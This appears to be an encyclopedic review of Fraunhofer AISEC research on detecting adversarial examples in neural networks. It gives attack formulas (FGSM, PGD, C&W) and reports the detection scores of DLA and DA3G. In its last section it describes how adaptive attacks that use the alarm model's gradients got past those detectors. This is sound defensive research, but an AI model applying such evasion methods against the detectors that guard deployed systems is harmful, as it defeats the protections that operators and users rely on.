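# Fraunhofer AISEC research on adversarial examples and neural network robustness

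## The research group, its papers and the problem they address

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a neural network misclassifies it, while a person still reads it correctly. Szegedy and colleagues first demonstrated the effect on image-recognition networks in 2014, and researchers have been developing new attacks and countermeasures ever since. Between 2020 and 2023, Philip Sperl, Konstantin Böttinger and colleagues at Fraunhofer AISEC, a German institute for applied IT security, proposed several defenses. These rely largely on the observation that the signals inside a network differ when it processes an adversarial example, and that a second network can learn to detect the difference.

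### The institute and the people

Claudia Eckert founded Fraunhofer AISEC in 2009 as a project group of an older Fraunhofer institute. It has been independent since December 2013, employs around 260 people and is on the research campus in Garching, near Munich. Its directors also hold chairs at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). According to a Fraunhofer AISEC press release of 22 October 2026, Franziska Boenisch became a director on 1 October, and Georg Sigl, a director since 2010, took over as managing director.

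The work on adversarial examples comes from a department that, according to Fraunhofer AISEC's *Cognitive Security Technologies*, researches both how to use AI to secure IT systems and how to secure AI systems against attack. The department also offers tests to harden such systems. *AI and Security* (Sperl, 2025), the slides of a talk given on 2 April 2025, gives Sperl's title as head of the department. Fraunhofer AISEC's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2024*, lists both Sperl and Gerhard Wunder as heads. Böttinger is the last author of all four papers behind Sperl's doctoral thesis. TUM's undated notice *Exploring the Intersection of AI and Cybersecurity* lists Böttinger at both the university's Chair of IT Security and Fraunhofer AISEC.

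### What counts as an adversarial example

The formal definition in Sperl (2023), in *Defending Neural Networks with Activation Analysis*, the thesis just mentioned, brings in a human judge. Let f(x; θ) be the class that a trained network with parameters θ assigns to an input x, and let H(x) be the class that a "human oracle" assigns, an idealized person about as good at the task as the network. Start from a benign input on which the two agree, so that f(x; θ) = H(x). A changed version x̃ is then an adversarial example if

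‖x̃ − x‖p ≤ ε,  H(x̃) = H(x)  and  f(x̃; θ) ≠ H(x̃).

The change, called a perturbation, is no larger than a small limit ε. A person sees the same thing as before, but the network's output no longer matches what the person sees.

Without the oracle, an attacker could repaint a 3 as an 8 and count the network's new answer as an error. Researchers running experiments on thousands of images don't ask a person about each one, so in practice they use the budget ε in place of human judgment. Sperl acknowledges that this is only a proxy and cites work by Sharif and colleagues and by Sen and colleagues on the need for better measures, but follows the field's usual practice.

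How good the proxy is depends partly on the norm, the rule for measuring the size of the change. A scan of a handwritten 7 from MNIST, a standard collection of small gray images of digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. If an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.1, a person still sees a 7 behind some faint grain, but the network may report a 3. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel, which is 0.1 in this case. The l2 norm is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is √(784 × 0.01) = 2.8. If the attacker instead turns a single black pixel in the corner white, both norms are 1. The second change is therefore larger than the first under the l-infinity norm but smaller under the l2 norm, and a network that withstands every change within an l-infinity budget may still fail under an l2 budget. Researchers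 also use the l0 norm, though less often, which counts the changed pixels (784 in the first case, 1 in the second).

The measure of robustness also depends on the attack. Some attacks work within a fixed ε, and for these Sperl reports the attack success rate, the share of attempts that fool the network. Others search for the smallest change that fools the network. These should always succeed if allowed a large enough change, so their success rate is uninformative. The average distance they need is more useful, because it is larger for a more robust network.

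### The attacks, and what the attacker knows

Five attacks recur in the group's experiments. All of them use the network's gradients, which measure how a small change to each pixel would alter the output. An attacker keeps the network's weights fixed and uses gradients to change the image, whereas training uses gradients to adjust the weights and reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the output is.

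The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues does this in a single step, moving every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss L for the correct class y:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇x L(f(x; θ), y)).

(The thesis prints a minus sign here and in the formulas for the next two attacks, but a minus sign would lower the loss.) The basic iterative method (BIM), by Kurakin and colleagues, takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and clips the result to stay within ε of the original image. Projected gradient descent (PGD), by Madry and colleagues, is nearly the same but starts at a random point and projects each intermediate result back into the permitted region around the original image. DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, sets no fixed limit on the size of the change. It treats the boundaries between classes as flat near the input and moves the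 input step by step until it crosses one.

The attack of Carlini and Wagner, usually shortened to C&W, sets up an optimization problem. In its l2 version the attacker picks a target class t and minimizes

‖x̃ − x‖₂² + c · max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x̃)ᵢ − Z(x̃)ₜ, −κ ).

Here Z(x̃)ᵢ is the network's raw score for class i, before it turns scores into probabilities. The first term keeps the change small. The second shrinks as the target class's score rises relative to the highest score among the other classes, and stops shrinking once the target leads by κ. The constant c balances the two terms, and κ, which attackers typically leave at 0, controls how confident the network must be in the wrong answer. Carlini and Wagner designed and successfully used the attack to break defensive distillation, a defense that trains a new network on the output probabilities of an old one.

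A result on robustness means little without a stated assumption about how much the attacker knows. A black-box attacker sees only the network's inputs and outputs, but can still train a substitute network and craft adversarial examples for it, which often work on the real network too. A gray-box attacker knows the target model completely, including its gradients, but does not know that a defense protects it. An adaptive attacker also knows the defense and attacks the combined system.

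Sperl calls this last setting white-box, which can be confusing because many researchers call an attack white-box whenever the attacker knows the network, even if there is no defense. Sperl also uses the term this way in a survey of attacks, describing C&W as the most powerful white-box method. Anyone reading that a detector withstood "white-box" attacks therefore has to check whether the attacker knew about the detector.

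The thesis adopts a strict standard from cryptography, Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should remain secure even when everything about it, including the countermeasures, is public. Sperl also asks that a defense work for different models and kinds of data and that its running costs stay manageable, but he ranks resistance to a fully informed attacker as most important. Gray-box experiments cannot show that a defense meets this demand, however good the scores, because they measure how a detector performs against an attacker who is not trying to evade it.

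### Catching the attack or training a sturdier network

The group tried two kinds of defense. One is a detector, which monitors the target model, the network that needs protection, at run time without changing it. In the group's designs, a second network, the alarm model, uses the target model's internal signals to classify inputs as adversarial or not. *DLA* (Sperl, Kao and colleagues, 2020), the group's best-known paper, presents it as an advantage that the target model's performance does not suffer. The drawback is that an alarm does not supply the right answer. For example, a car's detector can reject the image of a traffic sign without identifying the sign.

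The other approach changes the target model's parameters so that it classifies altered inputs correctly by itself. The usual method is adversarial training, in which the developer adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. Madry and colleagues cast it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E(x,y)∼D [ max over δ ∈ S of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ].

For a given image x with label y, the inner maximization finds the perturbation δ in the permitted set S that maximizes the loss. The outer minimization then adjusts the parameters θ to minimize this worst-case loss, averaged over the data distribution D. No one can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so an attack, typically PGD, approximates it.

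If PGD takes ten steps, each weight update in adversarial training needs ten extra gradient computations, so training takes roughly eleven times as long. Later work has narrowed the gap between fast single-step attacks and slower multi-step ones, but adversarial training has other limits. It prepares the network for the attacks used in training, and Sperl notes that a network trained against l-infinity perturbations may remain vulnerable to l2 attacks. Tramèr and colleagues also showed that black-box attacks can fool adversarially trained models. The group's alternative, entropic retraining, does not use adversarial examples and retrains the network with objectives from information theory.

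Certification is a stricter approach that aims to prove that no adversarial example exists within a given budget around an input. Sperl does not pursue it because it requires too much computation for many architectures and current certificates cover only known samples. The group's results are therefore empirical. They show which attacks failed, and a better attack could overturn them.

### Neuron coverage

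The decision to look inside the network came from software testing. A program runs through some of its code on a given input and skips the rest. Testers call the share of code that their inputs reach code coverage, and they try to raise it, since a bug in a line that never runs will never show itself. Pei and colleagues carried this over to neural networks, where the natural thing to count is neurons. Each layer computes

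hᵢ = σ(W hᵢ₋₁ + b),

which means that it takes the outputs of the layer before, forms weighted sums, adds a constant to each and applies a simple function σ. The most common choice for σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The resulting values are the neurons' activations, and neuron coverage records which neurons an input has activated. If four neurons output 0, 2.1, 0 and 0.7, the input has covered half of them.

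Odena and Goodfellow then reported promising results with coverage-guided fuzzing of neural networks. Fuzzing runs a program on many generated inputs to find ones that make it fail, and the coverage-guided kind keeps the inputs that reach untested parts of the program. Fraunhofer AISEC in Garching already had experience with fuzzing. Its publication list includes work on the subject by Böttinger from 2016 onward and a 2019 paper by Sperl and Böttinger.

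Testers use coverage to find inputs on which a network fails. The group reasoned in the other direction. If such inputs leave an unusual trace in the activations, then monitoring the activations of a network in service might reveal an attack as it happens. The coverage figure alone is too coarse for this, so the alarm model in DLA receives the activation values themselves, which in the small example are four numbers instead of "one half".

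Metzen and colleagues had already tried a similar approach, training a second classifier on a network's inner representations, and Lu and colleagues had built SafetyNet, a system that looks for telltale patterns in the late layers. Sperl and colleagues concentrated on the dense layers, in which every neuron receives all outputs of the previous layer, and tested the approach on images, text and audio. Sperl reports that adversarial examples produce a characteristic pattern whatever the attack method and type of data, and from this "optimistically" expects protection against attacks not yet invented. The introduction to the thesis limits this expectation to future attacks that resemble present ones. The evidence supports only this narrower claim, because the five attacks above use such similar methods. An attack designed to fool the alarm model as well is likely to produce a different pattern.

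Four papers and the thesis came out of this. DLA uses activations. Activation Anomaly Analysis extends the same two-network design to unusual data in general, whether or not an attacker caused it, and DA3G uses gradients instead of activations. Jan-Philipp Schulze co-wrote Activation Anomaly Analysis and DA3G. He joined the institute in January 2019, according to Fraunhofer AISEC's *About*, a page of author biographies. The thesis brings the four papers together, and Eckert was one of its two examiners.

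| Work | Authors | Year and venue |
|---|---|---|
| Dense-Layer-Analysis (DLA) | Sperl, Kao, Chen, Lei, Böttinger | 2020, IEEE European Symposium on Security and Privacy (EuroS&P) |
| Activation Anomaly Analysis | Sperl, Schulze, Böttinger | 2020, European machine-learning conference ECML PKDD (proceedings 2021) |
| Entropic retraining (*Optimizing Information Loss Towards Robust Neural Networks*) | Sperl, Böttinger | 2020, DYNAMICS workshop at the Annual Computer Security Applications Conference (ACSAC) |
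| DA3G | Schulze, Sperl, Böttinger | 2021, European Symposium on Research in Computer Security (ESORICS) |
| *Defending Neural Networks with Activation Analysis* (thesis) | Sperl | 2023, TU Munich (submitted in April, accepted in November) |

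## Detecting attacks from a network's internal signals

The alarm model in Dense-Layer-Analysis (DLA) has to be trained to recognize attacks, so the developer needs access to the target model, its benign training data and many adversarial examples.

### How DLA works

To protect a network with DLA, a developer first attacks it. Sperl created adversarial examples for every class, tried to spread the resulting errors evenly over the wrong classes, and recommends keeping only examples that fool the target model. He generated 60,000 adversarial examples from the MNIST training images and 10,000 from the test images, and 50,000 and 10,000 for CIFAR10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes.

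The developer then runs benign and adversarial images through the target model, ignores its classifications and records the activations of all its dense layers. For each image, the developer joins these activations into one list of numbers and labels it benign or adversarial. If the dense layers have 120, 84 and 10 neurons, the list has 214 entries.

Sperl trained the alarm model on the labeled lists for ten epochs, or passes through the data. The model has five hidden dense layers of 112, 100, 300, 200 and 77 neurons and two output neurons, one for each label. Sperl used the same architecture for both image collections to show that the method needs little tuning. In some cases the model underfitted, meaning it did not fit even its training data well.

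In use, the two networks run side by side, and the alarm model alerts a human expert if it detects an attack. A developer can train one alarm model per attack method and choose how many must detect an attack to trigger an alert, or train a single model on all the attacks.

Earlier detectors by Feinman et al. and Ma et al. also used hidden activations, but they first computed hand-designed features from the activations. DLA skips this step. However, Sperl acknowledges that Ma et al.'s detector has the advantage of needing no adversarial examples for training.

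Sperl projected the activations of LeNet5, a small digit classifier, onto a plane to see whether they differ between benign images and adversarial examples. The benign images formed a cluster for each digit, and the adversarial examples filled the gaps between the clusters. Examples made with the C&W attack overlapped most with the benign images.

### Gray-box results and controls

Sperl mainly reports F1 scores. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of alarms that are right, and recall, the share of attacks caught. If a test set contains equal numbers of attacks and benign inputs, and the detector flags a share T of the attacks and a share F of the benign inputs, then

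F1 = 2T / (1 + T + F).

A perfect detector scores 1, but one that flags every input (T = F = 1) still scores 2/3, so the useful part of the scale runs only from about 0.67 to 1.

These are the scores of alarm models that Sperl tested on the same attack used in their training. KerasExM and KerasExC are simple networks adapted from examples for the Keras software library, and ResNet is a deeper standard architecture.

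| Attack | LeNet5 (MNIST) | KerasExM (MNIST) | KerasExC (CIFAR10) | ResNet (CIFAR10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| C&W | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| DeepFool | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| PGD | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| BIM | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Detection is nearly perfect on digits but much weaker on photographs. By this measure, detecting C&W attacks on CIFAR10 works only slightly better than flagging every input.

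The method also worked on text and speech. Sperl's attack on film reviews replaced words with similar ones until a sentiment classifier changed its classification, and DLA detected the altered reviews with an F1 score of 0.97. For speech, Sperl attacked the speech-to-text system DeepSpeech with a method by Carlini and Wagner, and gave the alarm model a recurrent layer because recordings differ in length. The F1 score was 0.86. The alarm model detected every attack but also flagged a third of the benign recordings.

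One control tested whether the alarm model was just reacting to disturbed images, regardless of their effect on the target model. Sperl added benign images that were as noisy as the adversarial ones but that the target model still classified correctly. For FGSM, the F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.90 on LeNet5 and from 0.82 to 0.79 on ResNet. An alarm model that reacted to any disturbance would have done much worse, but noise evidently does cause some false alarms. Neither the thesis nor the 2019 preprint by Sperl and colleagues reports this control for C&W on CIFAR10, where detection was already weakest.

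The alarm model might also be detecting any misclassification, even without an attack. To test this, Sperl tried to train an alarm model to recognize benign images that the target model had misclassified, but failed on both image collections. This fits the hypothesis that attacks leave a trace of their own, but a failed training run is weak evidence. LeNet5 classified 97.6% of its training images correctly, leaving only about 1,440 errors to learn from, compared with 60,000 adversarial examples in the main experiment.

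### Attacks missing from the training data

An attacker is free to use a method that the developer did not train on. In the abstract of the EuroS&P version, Sperl and colleagues write that their experiments "indicate that we are able to detect future, yet unknown, attacks". The evidence comes from cross-tests, in which an alarm model trained on one attack has to detect another. The preprint lists every result. These are the F1 scores for KerasExC on CIFAR10:

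| Trained on | FGSM | C&W | DeepFool | PGD | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| C&W | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| DeepFool | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| PGD | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| BIM | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Alarm models trained on FGSM, DeepFool, PGD or BIM are practically interchangeable, but all four detect C&W attacks poorly. The same is true on ResNet, where they score between 0.43 and 0.47 on C&W.

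Each of these CIFAR10 tests used 10,000 benign and 10,000 adversarial images, so a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 score of 0.67. The scores on C&W are far below that, but that alone does not make a detector useless, because F1 gives a relatively high score for flagging everything. The preprint also reports accuracy, which equals (1 + T − F) / 2 on a balanced set, so F1 and accuracy together determine the detection rate T and the false-alarm rate F. The alarm model trained on DeepFool flagged about 30% of the C&W examples and 16% of the benign photographs, so it had picked up a faint signal but missed most of the attacks. On MNIST, the alarm model trained on PGD for LeNet5 scored only 0.62 on C&W, yet it caught about 45% of the attacks with roughly 1% false alarms, which is much more useful than flagging everything.

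The thesis omits these pairwise results and instead tests each alarm model on a mixture of all attacks. The scores for KerasExC range from 0.66 to 0.79, which Sperl counts as successful detection of previously unknown methods. But the mixture includes the attack that the alarm model was trained on and close relatives of it. The share of attacks in the mixture also affects the scores. In the preprint's version of the test for KerasExC, the accuracies and F1 scores imply that about five sixths of the inputs were attacks. Flagging every input would then give an F1 score of 0.91, higher than the 0.74 to 0.85 scored by the alarm models trained on a single attack.

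Sperl notes that only an alarm model trained on C&W could detect it on ResNet, and he takes this as a sign that C&W is the strongest of the attacks. The same result also counts against the claim about unknown attacks. DLA can recognize a new attack that works much like one in its training data, but C&W was different enough to evade it most of the time.

One remedy is to train the alarm model on all the attacks at once, and Sperl recommends this combined model for use in the field. On KerasExC it scores 0.77 against most attacks and 0.74 against C&W. The preprint's accuracies imply that it caught 92% to 98% of the attacks but also flagged about 57% of the benign photographs. On ResNet the false alarm rate was about 35%.

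### Which error is more common

The preprint and the thesis report different error rates for the alarm models trained on a single attack. In the preprint, Sperl and colleagues give mean CIFAR10 rates of 0.22 for false positives (benign images flagged) and 0.16 for false negatives (attacks missed). They conclude that DLA is more likely to raise a false alarm than miss an attack, and recommend it for security-sensitive settings. In the thesis, the rates are 0.14 for false positives and 0.21 for false negatives. Sperl finds there that missed attacks are more common and advises further tuning before DLA is used in such settings. The EuroS&P abstract gives no error rates.

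The underlying results appear to be the same, with the rates calculated differently. Take C&W on ResNet, where the preprint has 37% false positives and 22% false negatives. With 10,000 images of each kind, that means:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 attacks | 7,800 | 2,200 |
| 10,000 benign images | 3,700 | 6,300 |

Of the 11,500 alarms, 3,700 (32%) are false. Of the 8,500 images that passed, 2,200 (26%) are attacks. The thesis gives the same percentages, but reports 26% as the false-positive rate and 32% as the false-negative rate. It seems to divide by the number of alarms and non-alarms when it should divide by the number of attacks and benign images.

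Both versions report an F1 score of 0.73 for this case. The preprint's rates give that score, but the thesis's rates give 0.70. This supports the preprint, so false alarms were probably the more common error on CIFAR10. The thesis also has a smaller inconsistency, since the individual false-positive rates in its appendix average 0.17, not 0.14.

False alarms matter even more in deployment, because real attacks are rare. If 100 out of 100,000 inputs are attacks and the thesis's mean rates hold, DLA catches 79 of the attacks but also flags 14% of the 99,900 benign inputs, or 13,986 false alarms. The human expert then has to check about 14,000 inputs to find 79 attacks, or about 178 inputs per attack. With the preprint's rates, DLA catches 84 attacks and raises 21,978 false alarms, or about 263 inputs to check per attack. Even with the thesis's MNIST rates, a false-positive rate of 0.01 and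 a miss rate of 0.02, it catches 98 attacks and raises 999 false alarms.

Sperl warns of the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of judging a detector without considering how rare attacks are. He suggests giving the alarm model a single output neuron so that the developer can set the alarm threshold. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but let more attacks through.

### Other signals and other anomalies

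The group next tried the two-network design on other problems. In Activation Anomaly Analysis, the alarm model uses the activations of all the hidden layers in a network trained on normal data to detect any unusual input, such as a fraudulent card payment or a network intrusion. With only 100 known anomalies for training, plus random noise as artificial ones, the method matched or beat four others in 16 of 17 tests.

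DA3G, by Schulze, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), returns to adversarial examples but gives the alarm model gradients in place of activations. An attacker computes how the loss changes with each pixel. DA3G computes how it changes with each weight of the target model:

g = ∇θ L(f(x; θ), ĉ).

Computing the loss L requires the correct class, which is unknown for a new input, so DA3G uses the target model's predicted class, ĉ, instead. The gradient then measures how the weights would have to change to increase the network's confidence in that prediction.

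The last layer shows what this signal contains. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient for the weight from neuron j to class i is

(pᵢ − 1[i = ĉ]) · hⱼ,

where pᵢ is the probability that the network assigns to class i, hⱼ is the activation of neuron j, and the bracket is 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the others. If the network gives its prediction a probability of 0.55, the factor for that class is −0.45. At 0.999 it is only −0.001. The gradient is therefore made of activations scaled by the network's uncertainty. Sperl presents DA3G as a solution for cases in which the activations are unavailable, but computing this gradient requires them.

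Dhaliwal and Shintre (2018), in *Gradient Similarity*, had already detected attacks from gradients, with an AUC of 0.95 to 1.00. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random adversarial input above a random benign one, so guessing gives 0.5. It does not depend on the developer's choice of threshold. Their method condenses the gradient into a few measures, such as its length and its similarity to the gradients of training images, whereas DA3G passes on the raw values. Dhaliwal and Shintre had also tested against informed attackers, although Sperl names such testing as another difference from earlier gradient detectors.

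To save computation, DA3G uses only the gradients of the target model's last two layers. Its alarm model has hidden layers of 100, 50 and 10 neurons and trains for 500 epochs, normally on 40,000 adversarial examples. Sperl compared it with DLA and with ML-LOO, a detector by Yang and colleagues that erases parts of the input one at a time and measures how much the output changes. Because ML-LOO is slow, Sperl also restricted it to the last two layers, which may have weakened it. Sperl also tested on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grayscale images of clothing. The AUC ranges below cover two target models per dataset, with each detector trained on the attack it had to detect.

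| Data | Attack | DA3G | ML-LOO | DLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | PGD | 0.93–0.94 | 1.00 | 0.98–1.00 |
| MNIST | DeepFool, C&W | 1.00 | 0.91–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST | PGD | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST | DeepFool, C&W | 1.00 | 0.82–0.95 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR10 | PGD | 0.97–0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR10 | DeepFool, C&W | 0.98–1.00 | 0.73–0.82 | 0.97–0.98 |

DA3G clearly outperforms this version of ML-LOO on DeepFool and C&W, but it barely outperforms DLA on those attacks and does slightly worse on PGD. Gradients work as a substitute for activations, but the comparison gives little reason to prefer them.

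DLA looks far better here than before, with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.98 for C&W on CIFAR10, compared with an earlier F1 score of 0.73. Part of the gap comes from the change of measure. In the preprint, DLA caught 72% of C&W attacks on KerasExC with a false alarm rate of 24%, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.82 if the scores of benign and adversarial inputs follow bell curves of equal width. The rest must come from the new setup. Sperl retrained the target models, raising their accuracy on the CIFAR10 test images to 85.0% and 91.8%, from 79.0% for both in the thesis's DLA experiments. Sperl also gave DLA the same smaller alarm model as DA3G, trained it for 50 epochs instead of ten, and switched from targeted to untargeted attacks. Because these changes were made together, it is unclear which of them helped.

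Schulze and colleagues state that DA3G reliably detects known and unknown attacks. How well it detects unknown ones depends heavily on the attack. When Sperl left DeepFool or C&W out of the training data, the AUC for the missing attack was at least 0.91, but when he left out PGD, it was between 0.45 and 0.66, where guessing would give 0.5.

Sperl attributes this to vanishing gradients. DeepFool and C&W look for the smallest change that works, so they tend to stop just past the boundary between two classes, where the network is uncertain and the gradient is large. PGD uses its whole budget and can push an image deep into the wrong class. The network is then almost certain of its wrong answer, so the factor in the formula above is close to zero and the alarm model has little signal to use. An alarm model trained only on DeepFool and C&W has probably learned to associate large gradients with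 attacks, which would make a PGD example look harmless.

Sperl first noticed the small gradients on MNIST, where DA3G had trouble with PGD even after training on it, and concluded that the problem was probably specific to that simple dataset. But DA3G also failed on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR10 when PGD was left out of training, which contradicts this conclusion. He advises training on a gradient-based attack such as PGD together with DeepFool or C&W. When trained on a mixture of all three attacks, DA3G reached an AUC of 0.93 to 0.99 with 40,000 adversarial examples, but only 0.56 to 0.72 with 100.

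## Tests against attackers who know the detector, and the work's reception

The gray-box tests leave out the attacker who matters most by Sperl's own standard, one who knows about the detector and tries to evade it. Because the alarm model is also a neural network, such an attacker could use its gradients to find changes to an image that would prevent an alarm, just as they could use the target model's gradients to find changes that would alter the classification. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner used adaptive attacks to evade ten published detectors.

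### What a failed attack can prove

An adaptive attack searches for an image that fools both networks while staying close to the original. Finding one proves that the defense can fail, but a failed search does not prove that no such image exists. The search may have missed it because of, for example, too few steps, a poor step size or gradients that point in no useful direction. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner called the last problem obfuscated gradients. Sperl notes that it can make a network look robust against an attacker who knows everything about it, while a black-box attacker can still fool it.

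The success rate of any one attack is a lower limit on what the best attacker could achieve. Likewise, an adversarial example at a distance of 2 from the original shows that a change of that size is enough to fool the model, but a smaller one might also work. Researchers try to get closer to the best attacker's results by running several kinds of attack and tuning each one against the defended system.

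### The adaptive tests of DLA

Sperl tested DLA with one adaptive attack, the l2 version of C&W, using code that Carlini had published for breaking detectors. To give the attack a single network to work on, he merged the target model with the alarm model and added an eleventh class, "adversarial", to the ten image classes. Its score is

G(x)₁₁ = (1 + Z_D(x)) · maxⱼ Z_F(x)ⱼ,

where Z_F(x)ⱼ is the target model's raw score for class j and Z_D(x) is the alarm model's output, which is positive when it detects an attack. (If the largest class score is negative, the plus sign becomes a minus.) Suppose the largest class score is 7. An alarm output of 0.5 gives the eleventh class a score of 10.5, so "adversarial" wins. An output of −0.5 gives it only 3.5, and the ordinary classification stands. To succeed, the attack has to raise the score of a wrong image class above those of the other nine and of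 the eleventh class as well.

| Target model | Attack success without DLA | Attack success with DLA | Mean l2 distortion without DLA | Mean l2 distortion with DLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet5 (MNIST) | 100% | 44.6% | 2.17 | 4.42 |
| KerasExM (MNIST) | 100% | 97.6% | 1.51 | 2.72 |
| KerasExC (CIFAR10) | 100% | 53.3% | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| ResNet (CIFAR10) | 100% | 99.7% | 0.13 | 0.38 |

Sperl considers these figures a significant improvement. The successful attacks made changes about twice as large on three of the models and three times as large on ResNet. About half of the attacks on LeNet5 and KerasExC failed.

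The attack's failures are weaker evidence than they seem, because C&W sets no limit on the size of the change. An attacker could therefore turn an image of a 3 into an ordinary picture of an 8, which the target model would classify as an 8 and the alarm model would almost always let through. A solution exists for practically every image, but on LeNet5 the attack failed to find one 55.4% of the time.

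The choice of settings may be part of the reason. Sperl picked parameters that gave the attack a 100% success rate on the unprotected models, then kept them for the protected ones so that the results would be comparable. A real attacker, however, would adjust the parameters to the system under attack.

The distances are also hard to compare. The averages count only successful attacks, so for LeNet5 the average without DLA covers all the images, while the average with DLA covers fewer than half. If the attack failed mainly on the hardest images, the average for the full set would be higher than 4.42. But a better attack might have succeeded with much smaller changes.

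The 2019 preprint, in which Sperl and colleagues tested only two models, has quite different figures. On LeNet5, 99% of the adaptive attacks succeeded, with a mean distance 62% larger than without DLA. On KerasExC, 84.1% succeeded, but the mean distance rose from 0.14 to 5.06, a factor of 36. In the thesis, the attack on LeNet5 succeeded less than half as often, and the successful attacks on KerasExC made changes only a sixth as large. Sperl does not explain the difference in his account of the tests. The detector's design and the type of attack were the same, so the results probably depend heavily on how the attack was set up.

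In the preprint's abstract, Sperl and colleagues conclude that DLA "cannot be easily bypassed", which is hard to reconcile with a 99% attack success rate. They base this on a comparison with earlier detectors, which had raised the mean distance by only 10% and which Carlini and Wagner had bypassed every time.

### Whether visible changes count

Sperl also defends DLA by arguing that even the successful attacks "may not be considered successful", because his threat model allows only changes that a person cannot easily see. He shows adversarial images that fool the protected KerasExM and KerasExC, and describes their perturbations as clearly visible. The formal definition, which limits the size of the perturbation to ε, supports him in principle.

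However, Sperl sets no ε for these tests, and his own figures contradict the argument for ResNet. The attack fools the protected ResNet with a mean distortion of 0.38, less than the 0.43 it needs for the unprotected KerasExC. Both models classify the same kind of photographs, and Sperl counts the attacks on the unprotected KerasExC as successful, so the smaller distortion on ResNet should count too. He shows no images for the protected ResNet.

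A CIFAR10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 color values. If each runs from 0 to 1 and the attacker spreads the change evenly, an l2 distance of 0.38 shifts each value by 0.38/√3072 ≈ 0.007, or less than two steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The mean distance of 0.85 for KerasExC corresponds to about four steps. Researchers commonly allow eight steps per value in attacks on CIFAR10, which corresponds to an l2 distance of up to 1.74. Real perturbations are uneven and may stand out more than this calculation suggests, but a mean of 0.85 is not obviously outside what the field accepts as a small change. Distances also vary around the mean, and an attacker who can choose among many images will pick those that need the least alteration.

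In DLA's design, a human expert examines an input only after an alarm. If an attack evades the alarm model, the expert never sees the image, however conspicuous the perturbation. A visible perturbation therefore helps defenders only if someone is already looking at the inputs, and that person might notice the attack without DLA.

### The adaptive tests of DA3G

DA3G, which uses gradients as its signal, underwent a more demanding test. Sperl attacked it with C&W and with both the l-infinity and the l2 version of PGD, aiming each attack at the class the target model considered least likely. He also tried several step sizes to make PGD stronger. PGD works within a fixed budget, so here the success rate is informative. The l-infinity budget was 0.3 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 0.03 on CIFAR10, and the l2 budgets were 4.0 and 0.9. (The thesis assigns these numbers to the two norms the other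 way round, but a pixel cannot change by 4.0 if its brightness runs from 0 to 1.)

DA3G resisted attacks best on MNIST. The success rate of l-infinity PGD leveled off at 66.8% on KerasExM after 1,000 steps and at around 80% on LeNet5. DA3G was more vulnerable to the l2 version on these models. It also stopped some attacks on Fashion-MNIST, with little difference between the two versions.

DA3G gave little protection against PGD on CIFAR10. The l2 version of PGD succeeded in 96.1% of attempts on KerasExC after 100 steps, and both versions reached 100% on ResNet. Against C&W, DA3G nearly doubled the distortion of successful attacks on all three datasets, much as DLA had.

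After training on a mixture of attacks, DA3G had similar gray-box AUCs for KerasExM on MNIST (0.99) and ResNet on CIFAR10 (0.98), but an attacker who knew the detector and used l-infinity PGD failed a third of the time on the first model and never on the second.

Sperl points out that every adaptive attack got past DA3G with enough effort, and takes this as a sign that obfuscated gradients did not inflate the results. This is convincing for ResNet, which had no robustness left to overestimate, but less so for KerasExM on MNIST. A success rate that stops rising may mean that the attack has found every image it could have found, or that it is stuck, and running it longer would not show which.

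He also stresses that DA3G forces attackers to use more computing power, because PGD defeated the unprotected models within the minimum number of steps. The extra computation would matter to someone who has to alter images in bulk or in real time, but an attacker who needs only one image can run a few thousand steps on networks this small.

Sperl suggests that DA3G may be more useful where attackers have to keep their changes smaller than in his experiments. That could be true on MNIST, where a budget of 0.3 allows obvious changes. But on CIFAR10, the l-infinity budget of 0.03 was already slightly below eight brightness steps, so DA3G would have to be useful at stricter limits than usual.

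### The independent result and the reception

In June 2021, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, who were outside the group, tested DLA in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*. They found that the detector gave no protection under a standard perturbation limit, and DLA's authors confirmed the result. The group's own tests had left this question open. The failed attacks on KerasExC are stronger evidence of a weak attack than of a robust detector, and the argument about visible changes does not apply to an attacker who stays within the usual limit.

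Sperl submitted the thesis in April 2023, almost two years later, but he does not respond to this result or cite the 2021 paper. He still reports a significant improvement in protection "even during white-box adaptive attacks". He mentions two possible remedies, a tuned alarm threshold and a larger alarm model for ResNet, but lowering the threshold would add to the many false alarms on CIFAR10, and a larger alarm model would still have gradients that an informed attacker could use.

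The 2021 paper is also evidence that other researchers took DLA seriously. Bryniarski and colleagues selected it as one of four state-of-the-art detectors that nobody had yet broken, all from leading security or machine-learning conferences. They describe it as the most recent of the many defenses that look for attacks in a network's hidden activations.

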